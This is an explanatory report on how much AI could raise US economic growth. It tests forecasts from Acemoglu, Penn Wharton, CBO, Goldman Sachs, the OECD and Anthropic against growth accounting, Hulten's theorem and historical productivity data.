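# How fast could AI and automation make the economy grow? Forecasts tested against growth accounting, history and evidence from firms

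## How growth is measured and divided into its sources

Published forecasts of the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on economic growth range from an extra 0.1 percentage points a year to total growth of more than 30 per cent a year. The smallest increase would be hard to notice against US trend growth of about 2 per cent a year, but growth of more than 30 per cent would double the size of the economy in under three years.

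In this report, growth means the yearly percentage increase in real gross domestic product (GDP), which is a country's output of goods and services adjusted for inflation. Differences between growth rates are measured in percentage points. A rise from 2 to 3 per cent is one percentage point, although it means the economy is growing 50 per cent faster. The difference compounds over time, so output doubles in 35 years at 2 per cent growth and in 23 years at 3 per cent.

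A country can produce more if its people work more hours or produce more per hour. Economists call output per hour worked labour productivity. At ordinary rates, GDP growth is about equal to growth in hours plus growth in labour productivity, so if hours grow by 0.3 per cent and labour productivity by 1.5 per cent, GDP grows by about 1.8 per cent. The national accounts count only hours worked by people, so anything AI adds to GDP has to appear as higher labour productivity.

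### Growth accounting and the residual

Labour productivity has more than one source. A road crew with an excavator moves more earth per hour than a crew with shovels, and the machine accounts for the difference. A crew that plans its day better also moves more earth, with no new machine at all. Growth accounting separates these cases by splitting output growth into three contributions:

output growth = capital share × capital growth + labour share × hours growth + TFP growth

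Capital covers machines, buildings and software. The capital share is the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and the labour share is the fraction that goes to workers. The two shares add up to one. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so TFP growth is the output growth that more labour and capital do not explain.

Suppose output grows by 2 per cent, capital by 2.5 per cent and hours by 0.3 per cent, with a capital share of 0.4. Capital contributes 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0 point and hours contribute 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 points, which leaves 0.82 points for TFP. Labour productivity grows by 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 per cent. Capital deepening, a rise in capital per hour worked, contributes 0.4 × (2.5 − 0.3) = 0.88 points of that, and TFP contributes the other 0.82.

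Growth accounting weights each input by its share of income, on the assumption that firms hire workers and buy machines until the last unit earns just what it costs. Under that assumption, an input's income share equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1 per cent. Where firms have enough market power to charge well above cost, the weights are wrong, and the error becomes part of measured TFP.

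Statisticians cannot observe total factor productivity (TFP) directly. They measure output, capital, hours and income shares, and calculate TFP growth as the part of output growth that capital and hours don't explain, so it includes any errors in those measurements. It is also called the Solow residual, after Robert Solow, the American economist who set out the method in 1957. Solow applied it to the United States from 1909 to 1949, when output per hour roughly doubled, and found that extra capital explained only about an eighth of the rise. He called the remaining seven-eighths technical change, but he used the term for anything that shifts the relation between inputs and output, including better-educated workers and mismeasurement.

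The forecasts of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget and economic projections for the US Congress, show that TFP includes much besides new technology in the ordinary sense. CBO estimates the economy's capacity with a model of Solow's type, and *CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz, 2025) describes what changes TFP in that model. One factor is public infrastructure such as roads. The national accounts record almost no return on it because hardly anyone pays to use it, but CBO estimates that an extra dollar of it raises potential GDP by 12.4 cents, and the model counts that gain as productivity. Immigration also affects TFP. The recent wave of immigrants was younger and less educated than the existing workforce, which lowers TFP for about five years, while the scientists and engineers among them raise it slowly over ten. Cheaper oil and gas from leases on federal land raise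 it too.

Growth accounting also splits AI's contribution between capital deepening and TFP. The servers a company installs in a data centre count as capital, and the output they make possible counts largely as capital deepening. Only what AI yields beyond the normal return on that equipment counts as TFP. Labour productivity can therefore grow quickly during an investment boom while TFP grows slowly.

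### Level effects and growth effects

A new technology can raise output once, which economists call a level effect, or permanently raise the rate at which output grows, which they call a growth effect. Once a level effect is complete, growth returns to its old rate.

If a technology makes the economy 7 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, with the gain spread evenly over ten years, it adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth for that decade. An economy with a 2 per cent trend then grows by about 2.7 per cent a year for ten years and by 2 per cent a year afterwards, but stays 7 per cent larger permanently. If the extra 0.7 points were a growth effect instead, and so continued indefinitely, the economy would be about 23 per cent larger than otherwise after thirty years and 40 per cent larger after fifty.

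The two cases produce identical statistics for the first ten years, so even a decade of strong growth would not show whether AI had brought a lasting rise. A forecaster who claims a lasting rise has to explain why the gains would keep arriving, for instance because AI speeds up research and so the flow of later inventions.

### Hulten's theorem

Most of the cautious forecasts calculate how much a gain in one activity adds to the whole economy by using a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. A small productivity gain in one activity raises economy-wide TFP by that gain times the activity's sales as a share of GDP. If road haulage has sales worth 3 per cent of GDP and hauliers become 10 per cent more productive, TFP for the whole economy rises by 0.3 per cent. The hauliers can now do the same work with about a tenth less fuel, labour and equipment, and the resources they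 save, worth about 0.3 per cent of GDP, can produce something else. The calculation requires no other information about the economy, provided that markets work well enough for prices to reflect costs.

The theorem lets economists estimate AI's effect on TFP by multiplying the share of the economy AI affects by the proportional cost savings there. Daron Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.1 percentage points a year uses this kind of calculation. The result is a rise in the level of TFP, not a permanent increase in its growth rate. GDP rises somewhat more than TFP because higher productivity makes further investment worthwhile.

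It holds for small changes, because it treats the activity's share of GDP as fixed while the gain takes place. Suppose hauliers became ten times as productive, a gain of 900 per cent. Multiplying that by haulage's 3 per cent share of GDP would give a 27 per cent rise in TFP, which is far too high if the economy needs haulage in fixed proportion to everything else. In that case the gain would free at most nine-tenths of the resources used in haulage, and output would rise by about 2.8 per cent. If customers instead bought so much more haulage that they went on spending 3 per cent of GDP on it, output would rise by about 7 per cent. These answers differ because they assume different elasticities of substitution, which measure how easily one input or task can replace another. When the elasticity is below one, an activity that becomes cheap takes a shrinking share of spending and the scarce ones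 take a growing share, so each further improvement in the cheap activity adds less to output. Forecasters can ignore this if they expect AI to make some tasks a few per cent cheaper, but not if they expect it to make them nearly free.

### The US baseline

Forecasts of how much AI will add to growth need a baseline. For the United States, the usual choice is CBO's projection of potential GDP, the largest output the economy can sustain with its labour and capital in full use. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that potential GDP will grow by 2.1 per cent a year from 2026 to 2030 and by 1.8 per cent a year from 2031 to 2036. CBO attributes the slowdown to slower productivity growth, measuring productivity as output per member of the labour force rather than per hour.

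Labour adds little to growth. CBO's *Demographic Outlook* (2026) projects that the population will grow by 0.3 per cent a year over the next decade and 0.1 per cent a year after that. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that employers will add only 31,000 to 45,000 jobs a month after 2026, which is also about 0.3 per cent a year on a payroll of roughly 160 million. If labour supplies about 0.3 points throughout, productivity must supply about 1.8 points a year up to 2030 and 1.5 after that. This split is an estimate based on the job figures, but the later productivity figure matches the 1.5 per cent trend that the bond investor PIMCO takes from CBO in Advisor Perspectives' *U.S. Employment Volatility Masks Structural Shift* (2026). PIMCO combines that trend with labour force growth of 0.5 per cent, a rate that reflects earlier immigration policy.

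Employment may add even less than 0.3 points a year to growth in the near term. *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth* (2026), by the Federal Reserve staff economists Murray and Vidangos, estimates potential growth in 2025 at 2.3 per cent, with 0.8 points from employment and 1.5 from productivity. Its estimate for 2026 is 1.4 per cent, nearly all from productivity, because net immigration and population growth have fallen sharply. In the same data, employment contributed about 2.6 points a year in the 1970s.

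CBO's baseline already includes 0.1 percentage points a year of productivity growth from AI, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections*. CBO expects this to leave output 1 per cent higher in 2036 than it would be without AI, as Bove reported in *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (2026). Anyone who adds a separate AI estimate to the 1.8 per cent counts that tenth of a point twice. For the rest of the productivity forecast, CBO takes a weighted average of the past 25 years of TFP growth and adjusts it for policies or changes that depart from that experience, as Betz explained. The forecast cannot be evidence that AI will do little, because CBO assumes that the next decade will resemble the past 25 years, with a modest allowance for AI.

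*The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026), by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, breaks down growth by source back to 1953, which puts labour's contribution in longer context. It also gives the administration's own forecast. In the table below, "people and hours" combines the council's figures for population, labour force participation, employment and the working week.

| Period | People and hours | Output per hour, nonfarm business | Adjustment to whole economy | Real output growth |
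|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–2019 | 1.3 | 2.1 | −0.3 | 3.0 |
| 1953–1973 | 1.4 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 3.7 |
| 2007–2019 | 0.7 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1.8 |
| 2019–mid-2025 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Administration forecast, mid-2025–2036 | 0.4 | 2.9 | −0.5 | 3.0 |

All figures are percentage points a year, and rounding leaves some rows a tenth or two off their totals. The adjustment column is needed because the national accounts assume that productivity does not grow in government and households. The usual headline figure, which covers nonfarm business, therefore overstates productivity growth for the whole economy in most periods. A forecast that mixes the two measures can be several tenths of a point too high or too low.

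The administration forecasts economic growth of 3 per cent a year, the same as the country's average from 1953 to 2019. Changes in population and working hours contributed 1.3 percentage points of that earlier growth but would contribute only 0.4 points in the forecast, so output per hour would have to grow by 2.9 per cent a year, up from 2.1 per cent.

### What faster growth would require

The growth-accounting equation can also run in reverse, from a target for GDP to the productivity growth behind it. One more condition is necessary. In steady growth, capital grows at the same rate as output; if it grew more slowly, workers would run short of equipment, and if it grew faster, each new machine would add less than the one before. With that condition the equation reduces to:

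required TFP growth = labour share × (GDP growth − hours growth)

The next table uses a capital share of 0.4, hence a labour share of 0.6, and hours growing by 0.3 per cent a year.

| GDP growth (% a year) | Labour productivity growth needed (%) | Part from capital deepening (points) | Part from TFP (points) | Years for GDP to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (CBO, 2031–2036) | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 39 |
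| 3 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 23 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 14 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 7 |
| 20 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 11.8 | 4 |

At 20 per cent growth, simple addition becomes less accurate, and exact compounding gives TFP growth of 11.4 per cent instead of 11.8. Both figures are more than ten times the baseline, so the difference hardly matters.

The 5 per cent row is already outside modern US experience, because it requires labour productivity to contribute 4.7 points to growth every year. In the Federal Reserve series, which begins in 1960, labour productivity's largest contribution to potential growth in any year is 3.1 points, in 1966, and its late-1990s peak is 2.9.

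If total hours worked grew by 1.3 per cent a year, as they did from 1953 to 2019, the TFP growth needed for 5 per cent growth would fall from 2.8 to 2.2 per cent. A rise in the capital share, and so a fall in labour's share, could reduce it far more. If machines could do all the work, the TFP growth needed would fall towards zero, because output could be reinvested in more machines without a shortage of workers limiting growth. Forecasts of explosive growth, meaning about 30 per cent a year or more, start from that possibility.

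Higher investment can make up for slow TFP growth, but only for a time. Suppose TFP grows by 1 per cent a year, which with the other assumptions supports steady GDP growth of about 2 per cent. For GDP to grow by 5 per cent, capital would have to grow by about 9.6 per cent a year, almost twice as fast as output. After ten years the economy would need about 50 per cent more capital per dollar of output, and the share of income invested would have to keep rising. Once capital grew only as fast as output, GDP growth would return to 2 per cent. The boom would be a level effect, making the economy larger without raising its long-run growth rate, even though it would look like a new trend for a decade.

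The arithmetic also ignores a link between hours and capital. PIMCO's economists point out in Advisor Perspectives that machines need people to use them, so a stagnant workforce can in time discourage investment too. Unless AI does the work that additional workers would have done, the productivity figures in the table become harder to reach just when slow labour growth makes them more necessary.

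### Three meanings of "ceiling"

People who argue about how fast the economy can grow often have different time spans in mind. They may mean the fastest growth a country can achieve in a single year, average over a decade, or sustain indefinitely, and evidence about one of these is poor evidence about the others.

Growth can beat its trend in a single year because idle workers and factories are put back to use. The Council of Economic Advisers forecasts growth of 3.5 per cent in 2026, partly because output lost in the government shutdown of late 2025 will return, and then growth near 3 per cent. The Congressional Budget Office sees a two-thirds chance of growth between 0.5 and 3.9 per cent in 2026. Even growth at the top of that range would provide almost no evidence about AI's effect.

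Averaging growth over a decade smooths out most recessions and rebounds, but the average can still depend on temporary sources, such as an investment boom or a large generation reaching working age. Poorer countries can also grow by copying the technology of richer ones. The United States lacks that source because it is a frontier economy, already using the best available technology. Its potential growth averaged about 4.2 per cent a year in the 1960s, according to the Federal Reserve data. A growing workforce, boosted by the one-time entry of the baby boom generation, supplied 1.7 points of that.

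Lasting GDP growth can come only from growth in hours and TFP, with capital keeping pace. With hours now growing by 0.3 per cent a year, GDP would grow by about 2.1 per cent a year if whole-economy productivity grew as fast as it did from 1953 to 2019. That is close to what CBO expects. If productivity grew as fast as it did from 1953 to 1973, GDP would grow by about 2.6 per cent. Lasting GDP growth of 3 per cent would therefore require US productivity to grow faster than in the strongest two decades of that record, and to keep doing so. The 2.9 per cent productivity growth in the Council of Economic Advisers' forecast has a precedent in the years 1948 to 1963. Those fifteen years are long enough to cover a forecast that ends in 2036, but they are a weak basis for calling 3 per cent the new trend.

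## The view that AI adds about a tenth of a point a year

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (*Economic Policy*, 2024) that AI will raise US TFP by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, and GDP by between 0.9 and 1.6 per cent. He accepts the productivity gains that early experiments found and asks how much of the economy they apply to.

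### Four inputs

Acemoglu treats the economy as a large set of tasks. AI can make a task cheaper by taking it over or by helping the person who does it, and he counts both. Hulten's theorem implies that TFP rises by the affected tasks' share of GDP times the average cost saving in them. He calculates each of these from two other numbers, so he needs four inputs.

Acemoglu takes the share of work that AI could do from Eloundou and colleagues (2024). They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, to rate more than 19,000 tasks in O*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves. Each rating is the portion of a task that AI could perform, including with software that developers have yet to build on top of language models. Acemoglu drops every task with a rating of half or less, combines the rest into occupations and weights these by their share of US wages from 2019 to 2022. The result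 is 20 per cent of wages, which he treats as 20 per cent of GDP.

Much of that work would cost more to automate than it would save. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) estimated that firms could profitably automate 23 per cent of exposed tasks within ten years, but they studied only computer vision, software that interprets images. Acemoglu applies their figure to writing, programming and everything else because he has no estimate for other kinds of AI, and he admits this is "not an innocuous step". Applying the 23 per cent figure reduces the affected share of GDP from 20 to 4.6 per cent.

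He puts the saving on labour at 27 per cent, the average of two experiments from 2023. Noy and Zhang found that people with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, finished short writing tasks 40 per cent faster. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found a productivity gain of 14 per cent among customer service staff. He leaves out a study by Peng and colleagues, in which programmers worked 56 per cent faster, because it tested one narrow coding job that suited the tool unusually well.

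Wages are only part of what a task costs. In the industries that do the exposed work, labour's share is 53.5 per cent, according to US national accounts for 2018 to 2022, so a 27 per cent saving on labour is a 14.4 per cent saving overall. The whole calculation is:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

TFP is therefore 0.66 per cent higher after ten years, which adds between 0.06 and 0.07 percentage points a year to its growth.

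Acemoglu calls this an upper bound, partly because firms may adopt AI slowly. Fewer than 1.5 per cent of US businesses had invested in it in 2019. He also expects a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first falls while firms make investments in a new technology that official statistics don't count, and rises later. One study he cites put the flat part of that curve at 20 years or more for digital technology.

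### Hard tasks and the step to GDP

The experiments tested work that AI learns easily. Acemoglu calls a task easy to learn if success can be measured reliably and the link between actions and results is simple, as in boiling an egg. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is harder to learn because the answer depends on the patient's history and nobody has a large collection of diagnoses known to be right. AI would have to copy doctors' diagnoses, including the wrong ones, so Acemoglu expects it to do about as well as an average doctor, which leaves less room for savings.

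His research assistant labelled 500 tasks by hand as easy or hard, and a statistical model trained on those labels sorted all 4,089 exposed tasks. The model classed about 73 per cent of them, weighted by wages, as easy. For the hard tasks, Acemoglu assumes a labour saving of 7 per cent, half the customer service result. AI then cuts costs by 14.4 per cent on easy tasks, which are worth 3.3 per cent of GDP, and by 3.7 per cent on hard tasks, which are worth 1.3 per cent. This lowers the total to about 0.53 per cent. The 7 per cent is a guess, but the total would still be 0.48 per cent if AI saved nothing on hard tasks.

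How much a TFP gain raises GDP depends on how much firms invest in response. If capital grows at the same rate as output, the GDP gain is the TFP gain divided by one minus the capital share. Acemoglu uses a capital share of 0.43, which multiplies the TFP gain by 1.75 and gives a GDP gain over ten years of 0.93 per cent with hard tasks and 1.16 per cent without them. If firms instead invest as heavily as they did in earlier automation, and complete that investment within the ten years, his fuller model gives 1.4 to 1.56 per cent. Together, these estimates imply roughly 0.09 to 0.16 percentage points of GDP growth a year.

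He adds that investment beyond what capital needs to grow as fast as output raises GDP without making consumers better off, because households fund it by consuming less. The economist Tyler Cowen disputes this in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), arguing that the cost of additional investment does not cancel the gains from it. This disagreement is about welfare and does not change the GDP figures.

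### Reworking the sum

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, repeated Acemoglu's exercise a year later with some different inputs. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) puts the exposed share of the economy at 40 per cent, twice Acemoglu's figure. He expects labour savings to grow from 25 to 40 per cent over the coming decades. He keeps Acemoglu's figure of 23 per cent for the share of tasks worth automating. Acemoglu also tried 30 per cent, based on a scenario in which computer vision gets cheaper by 10 per cent a year.

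The table applies Acemoglu's formula to these values. The estimates in the rows with 40 per cent labour savings are on the high side, because they assume savings in the first ten years that Arnon expects only later.

| Inputs | Share of GDP affected (%) | Overall cost saving (%) | Rise in TFP over ten years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's original | 4.6 | 14.4 | 0.66 |
| 30% of exposed tasks profitable, not 23% | 6.0 | 14.4 | 0.9 |
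| Labour saving of 40%, not 27% | 4.6 | 21.4 | 1.0 |
| Exposure of 40%, not 20% | 9.2 | 14.4 | 1.3 |
| Exposure and profitable share both raised | 12.0 | 14.4 | 1.7 |
| All three raised | 12.0 | 21.4 | 2.6 |

Raising all three adds about a quarter of a point a year to TFP growth. With Acemoglu's simpler adjustment for investment, GDP ends up 4.5 per cent higher, which adds 0.44 points a year to growth. That is several times his estimate, but US growth would still be well below 3 per cent.

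Exposure makes the biggest difference. Arnon's figure is higher because he reads the same ratings differently from Acemoglu, not because AI has improved. Eloundou and colleagues gave a score of 0.5 to tasks of which AI could do 50 to 90 per cent. Acemoglu reads that score as exactly half and excludes those tasks, whereas Arnon counts them at 70 per cent. Arnon also gives more weight to tasks of which AI could do 90 to 99 per cent. His reading is closer to the raters' definitions, so 40 per cent is the better figure even for someone who accepts the rest of Acemoglu's argument.

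Later experiments have had less effect on the estimated saving on labour. Arnon lists seven studies, two of them from 2025, with gains from about 10 to 55 per cent and an average of 25 per cent. Cui and colleagues (2025), for example, found that software developers with an AI assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks. A labour saving of 40 per cent is a projection above the 25 per cent average.

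The share of tasks worth automating has the weakest evidence behind it and could be much higher. If firms could profitably use AI for every exposed task, with exposure at 40 per cent and Acemoglu's original savings, TFP would rise by 5.8 per cent and GDP by about 10 per cent, or nearly a point a year. Nobody has shown that firms could do this, but the only estimate that rules it out is for image-reading software, and the cost of applying a language model to a new task may be quite different.

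### The Penn Wharton and CBO estimates

Arnon adds a timetable for AI adoption to Acemoglu's formula. He assumes that AI will spread in a similar way to personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing, each of which had reached 40 to 50 per cent of workers about ten years after its launch. On that assumption, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and about 0.2 at its peak in 2032, before the effect fades to about 0.1 by the end of the 2030s. He projects that TFP will be 1.5 per cent higher in 2035 than it would be without AI, nearly 3 per cent higher in 2055 and 3.7 per cent higher in 2075.

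Nearly all of this is a one-time gain rather than a lasting increase in growth. A little under 0.04 points a year persists because the industries that use AI most, whose productivity was already growing faster, become a larger part of the economy.

Most of the long-run gain in Arnon's forecast depends on AI getting better. With Arnon's current inputs and Acemoglu's labour share, complete adoption would raise TFP by only about 1.2 per cent. Arnon reaches 3.7 per cent mainly by assuming that the share of GDP affected grows from just under 10 to 15 per cent over two decades while labour savings rise to 40 per cent.

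Arnon's 1.5 per cent is more than twice the comparable figure in Acemoglu's paper, a TFP gain of 0.66 per cent. It is often compared with Acemoglu's GDP range instead, and looks almost the same, but Arnon gives one figure for both TFP and GDP and shows no addition for the investment that higher productivity would encourage. If capital grew in step with output, Arnon's TFP gain would imply about 2.6 per cent more GDP by 2035.

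Arnon also cites newer evidence on adoption, a survey by Bick and colleagues (2025) in which 26 per cent of workers used generative AI in their jobs in the second half of 2024. That is a somewhat faster uptake than that of earlier technologies. It makes Acemoglu's 2019 figure a poor guide to how quickly AI is spreading, although the survey measured use by workers rather than investment by firms.

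The Congressional Budget Office first adjusted its forecast for AI in February 2026, adding 0.1 points a year to the past trend in TFP growth, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* attributes the extra growth to both investment in AI and its use. The adjustment has little effect on the headline forecast. CBO (2026) lists AI as one of several supports for growth in 2027 and 2028, but expects slower growth in the labour force and the fading stimulus from the 2025 tax and spending law to offset these supports. It forecasts GDP growth of 1.8 per cent a year.

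The allowance has critics on both sides. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns that the government is already relying on gains from AI to offset the costs of tariffs and lower immigration, and that those gains may not arrive. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of CBO, would assume a larger boost, though he told Columbia Gorge News that he doesn't think "anybody can know" the real number.

These three estimates agree, but they are not three separate findings. Arnon took his formula, task ratings and 23 per cent figure from the same sources Acemoglu used, and CBO's forecast mostly extends the past trend.

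### Objections and Acemoglu's replies

The most damaging objection is that the formula counts only savings on work that people already do. It leaves out new products, new kinds of work and faster science. Acemoglu accepts that new tasks and products mattered a great deal for electricity and the internet, and that they could add more than the savings he counts. He leaves them out because they are hard to measure and because he thinks AI companies are concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* he says of the new tasks, "I don't think we know those yet". His small number therefore rests partly on a prediction about what companies will choose to build, which none of his four inputs tests.

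He also argues that some new tasks would raise GDP while doing harm. In an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), students would pay an average of $53 a month to stay on TikTok or Instagram while others used them, but would pay $19 a month to get everyone they knew, including themselves, off the platforms. Applying that ratio to social media, digital advertising and cyberattacks, Acemoglu calculates that these could add 2 per cent to GDP while lowering welfare by the equivalent of 0.72 per cent. He calls the calculation very speculative. Such harm is no reason to expect slower growth, because GDP includes the revenue from harmful activities.

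He replies that large scientific advances are unlikely to affect the economy within ten years. Cowen objects in Marginal Revolution that if many of the gains came in years 10 to 15, the paper would be misleading even though its wording was defensible. The objection seems right when people use the estimate as a long-run forecast. Leaving out faster research also makes it almost certain that the estimate will show a rise in the level of output rather than a lasting rise in its growth rate.

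Another criticism is that Acemoglu's inputs keep AI close to its 2023 abilities. He has a partial answer, since the exposure ratings allow for later software and his variant with cheaper computing still gives only 0.9 per cent. He also expects the next tasks to be harder than those in the experiments, so average savings could fall even as the technology improves. But his estimates of savings come from experiments with GPT-3.5 and other early tools, and his figure for harder tasks is an assumption. AI that could reliably do whole jobs would raise the exposed share, the profitable share and the savings together, and these increases would multiply one another.

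Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes, but this limitation barely affects Acemoglu's result, though critics sometimes treat it as a flaw in his arithmetic. If costs fall by 14.4 per cent in 4.6 per cent of the economy, the theorem gives a rise in output of 0.66 per cent. The exact rise is 0.67 per cent when people need the affected tasks in fixed proportion to everything else, and 0.72 per cent when their spending on those tasks stays constant.

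The theorem fails if AI does far more than he expects, so forecasts of much larger effects need a different model. If AI cut costs by 90 per cent in half the economy, multiplying the two numbers would give a gain of 45 per cent. But output would rise by 82 per cent in the fixed-proportion case and would more than triple with constant spending.

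## The view that AI adds as much as electricity or computers did

A middle group of forecasters expects AI to add roughly 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth for a decade or two. They expect it to raise productivity about as much as electricity or computers did, because they see it as a general-purpose technology, which most industries use and which leads to further inventions. US growth would rise from a trend of 2 per cent a year to between 2.5 and 3.5 per cent. Most of these forecasters use much the same method as Acemoglu, multiplying the share of tasks AI affects by the savings on those tasks, but they get a larger answer because they start from larger estimates.

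### Larger numbers for the same kind of sum

The best-known estimate comes from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues calculate that generative AI could raise US labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. They judged that AI could do 13 of the 39 kinds of work activity in O*NET, up to a difficulty of 4 on a seven-point scale, which is the level of working out the interest cost of financing a new building. They left out jobs that people do mainly outdoors or with their hands. On this basis, they estimated that AI could automate a quarter of US work, including 46 per cent of the work in office administration and 6 per cent in construction.

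They then assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half of the work, which make up 7 per cent of employment. Another 63 per cent of workers would keep their jobs and get more done, and the remaining 30 per cent would see little change. Most of those who lost their jobs would find new ones that were only slightly less productive, so they would still add to output. In March 2026 the bank still expected AI to displace 6 to 7 per cent of workers in the long run, or about 11 million jobs (Fortune, 2026).

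If nobody lost their job, the estimate would fall only to 1.2 points. Most of the estimate therefore depends on how much more the other workers produce, and the evidence on this is thin. Hatzius and colleagues used five studies of firms that had adopted AI. In those studies, adoption raised annual growth in output per worker by 1.7 to 6.8 points, with a median of 2.6. The studies date from 2019 to 2022 and concern older kinds of AI. Firms that adopt a new technology early are often well run and already growing quickly, and some of their gains may come from taking customers from rivals, which adds nothing to GDP.

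Exposure explains little of the gap between the two estimates, since Goldman's 25 per cent of work is close to Acemoglu's 20 per cent. The gap arises mainly because Acemoglu drops 77 per cent of the exposed tasks, on the grounds that automating them would not be profitable, while Goldman's economists drop none. They allow for slow adoption by starting the forecast period later, when about half of businesses use generative AI. The two estimates can therefore refer to different decades, and both could turn out right if adoption is slow enough.

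Goldman's estimate also depends heavily on its assumptions. If AI could manage only tasks of difficulty 2, such as skimming a short article for its main point, the gain would be 0.3 percentage points a year. If it could manage tasks of difficulty 6, such as analysing the cost of medical care in all US hospitals, the gain would be 2.9 points. Spreading the same gains over 20 years instead of ten halves the yearly effect.

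The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel took Acemoglu's formula and replaced his inputs with their own reading of the research. In Arab News, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel report a result of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. The bottom of that range is Acemoglu's estimate. To reach the median with his cost saving of 14.4 per cent, AI would have to change 47 per cent of the economy in ten years, rather than his 4.6 per cent. Even with a labour saving of 40 per cent, it would have to change about 32 per cent.

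Economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, did the calculation industry by industry. In 2024 Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. They tried different assumptions about how much work AI can do and how fast firms adopt it, whereas Acemoglu used one figure for each. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* (2025), Filippucci, Gal and colleagues extended the work to the G7 countries. They expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries well placed to benefit, such as the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan.

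The most recent version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), covers 65 US industries and estimates that AI adds up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Knowledge-intensive services gain most and manual work least. This unevenness could slow growth across the economy, because spending shifts towards the industries that improve least, but the effect is not large enough to overturn the estimate.

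Acemoglu's 0.07 is lower than Goldman's 1.5 partly because his figure is for TFP and theirs is for labour productivity, but converting his to labour productivity raises it to at most about 0.12.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, estimates from records of what people use Claude for that AI could add 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year to growth. *AI Economics* (2026), which reports this estimate, notes that Anthropic and Acemoglu use the same accounting framework. Their evidence on savings differs, as Acemoglu's came from experiments. Anthropic later adjusted its figures for unreliable answers, which reduce the savings because someone has to check the work and sometimes redo it. The figures probably still overstate the savings on similar work elsewhere, because people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

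In their review of this literature, Haskel and Corrado call the shared method "task accounting" and note that its results for labour productivity range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year. Several groups arrive at about one point, but their agreement is weak evidence for that figure because they use similar lists of tasks and can all choose inputs from the same wide range.

### The argument from earlier technologies

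*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) compares AI with past technological revolutions instead of relying on task inputs, and concludes that AI should add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Hatzius and colleagues use history to check their task estimate. They estimate that US labour productivity growth rose by about 1.5 points a year for ten years after the booms that followed the electric motor and the personal computer.

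With both electricity and computers, the boom began about 20 years after the invention, when roughly half of businesses had adopted it. That delay counts against expecting similar gains from AI soon. Aghion and Bunel apply the historical rate to the next decade, while Goldman's economists assume the boom will start once half of businesses have adopted AI. If AI took as long as the electric motor, counting from the chatbots of 2022, its boom would begin in the early 2040s.

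The comparison also starts from technologies already known to have succeeded. It shows that a gain of about one point a year is possible in a frontier economy, but not that AI is comparable to those technologies. It also can't show whether AI might do more, since neither electric motors nor computers could do most of the work of inventing their successors. Aghion and his co-authors call their median of 0.68 a lower bound because it leaves out AI's potential to automate the production of ideas, though they add that weak competition among AI companies could reduce the gain.

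### From an estimate to a growth forecast

Goldman Sachs included only part of the 1.5 points in its own forecast of US growth. In October 2023 it added 0.1 points for 2027, rising to 0.4 in 2034, bringing its growth forecast for 2034 to 2.3 per cent, as reported in Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman lifts US, global long-term growth forecasts on AI boost* (2023). Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* gives two reasons for the gap. The existing trend already includes decades of gains from computers and software, so adding all of AI's effect would count some progress twice. Underlying productivity growth also tends to slow as countries develop, and AI has to offset that slowdown before growth can rise.

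The forecast had barely changed two years later. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) gives potential growth of 2.1 per cent a year up to 2029 and 2.3 per cent in the early 2030s. People who add 1.5 points to a 2 per cent trend get 3.5 per cent, well above the bank's own forecast. Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026), published in September, puts AI's current net contribution to US growth at about 0.1 points.

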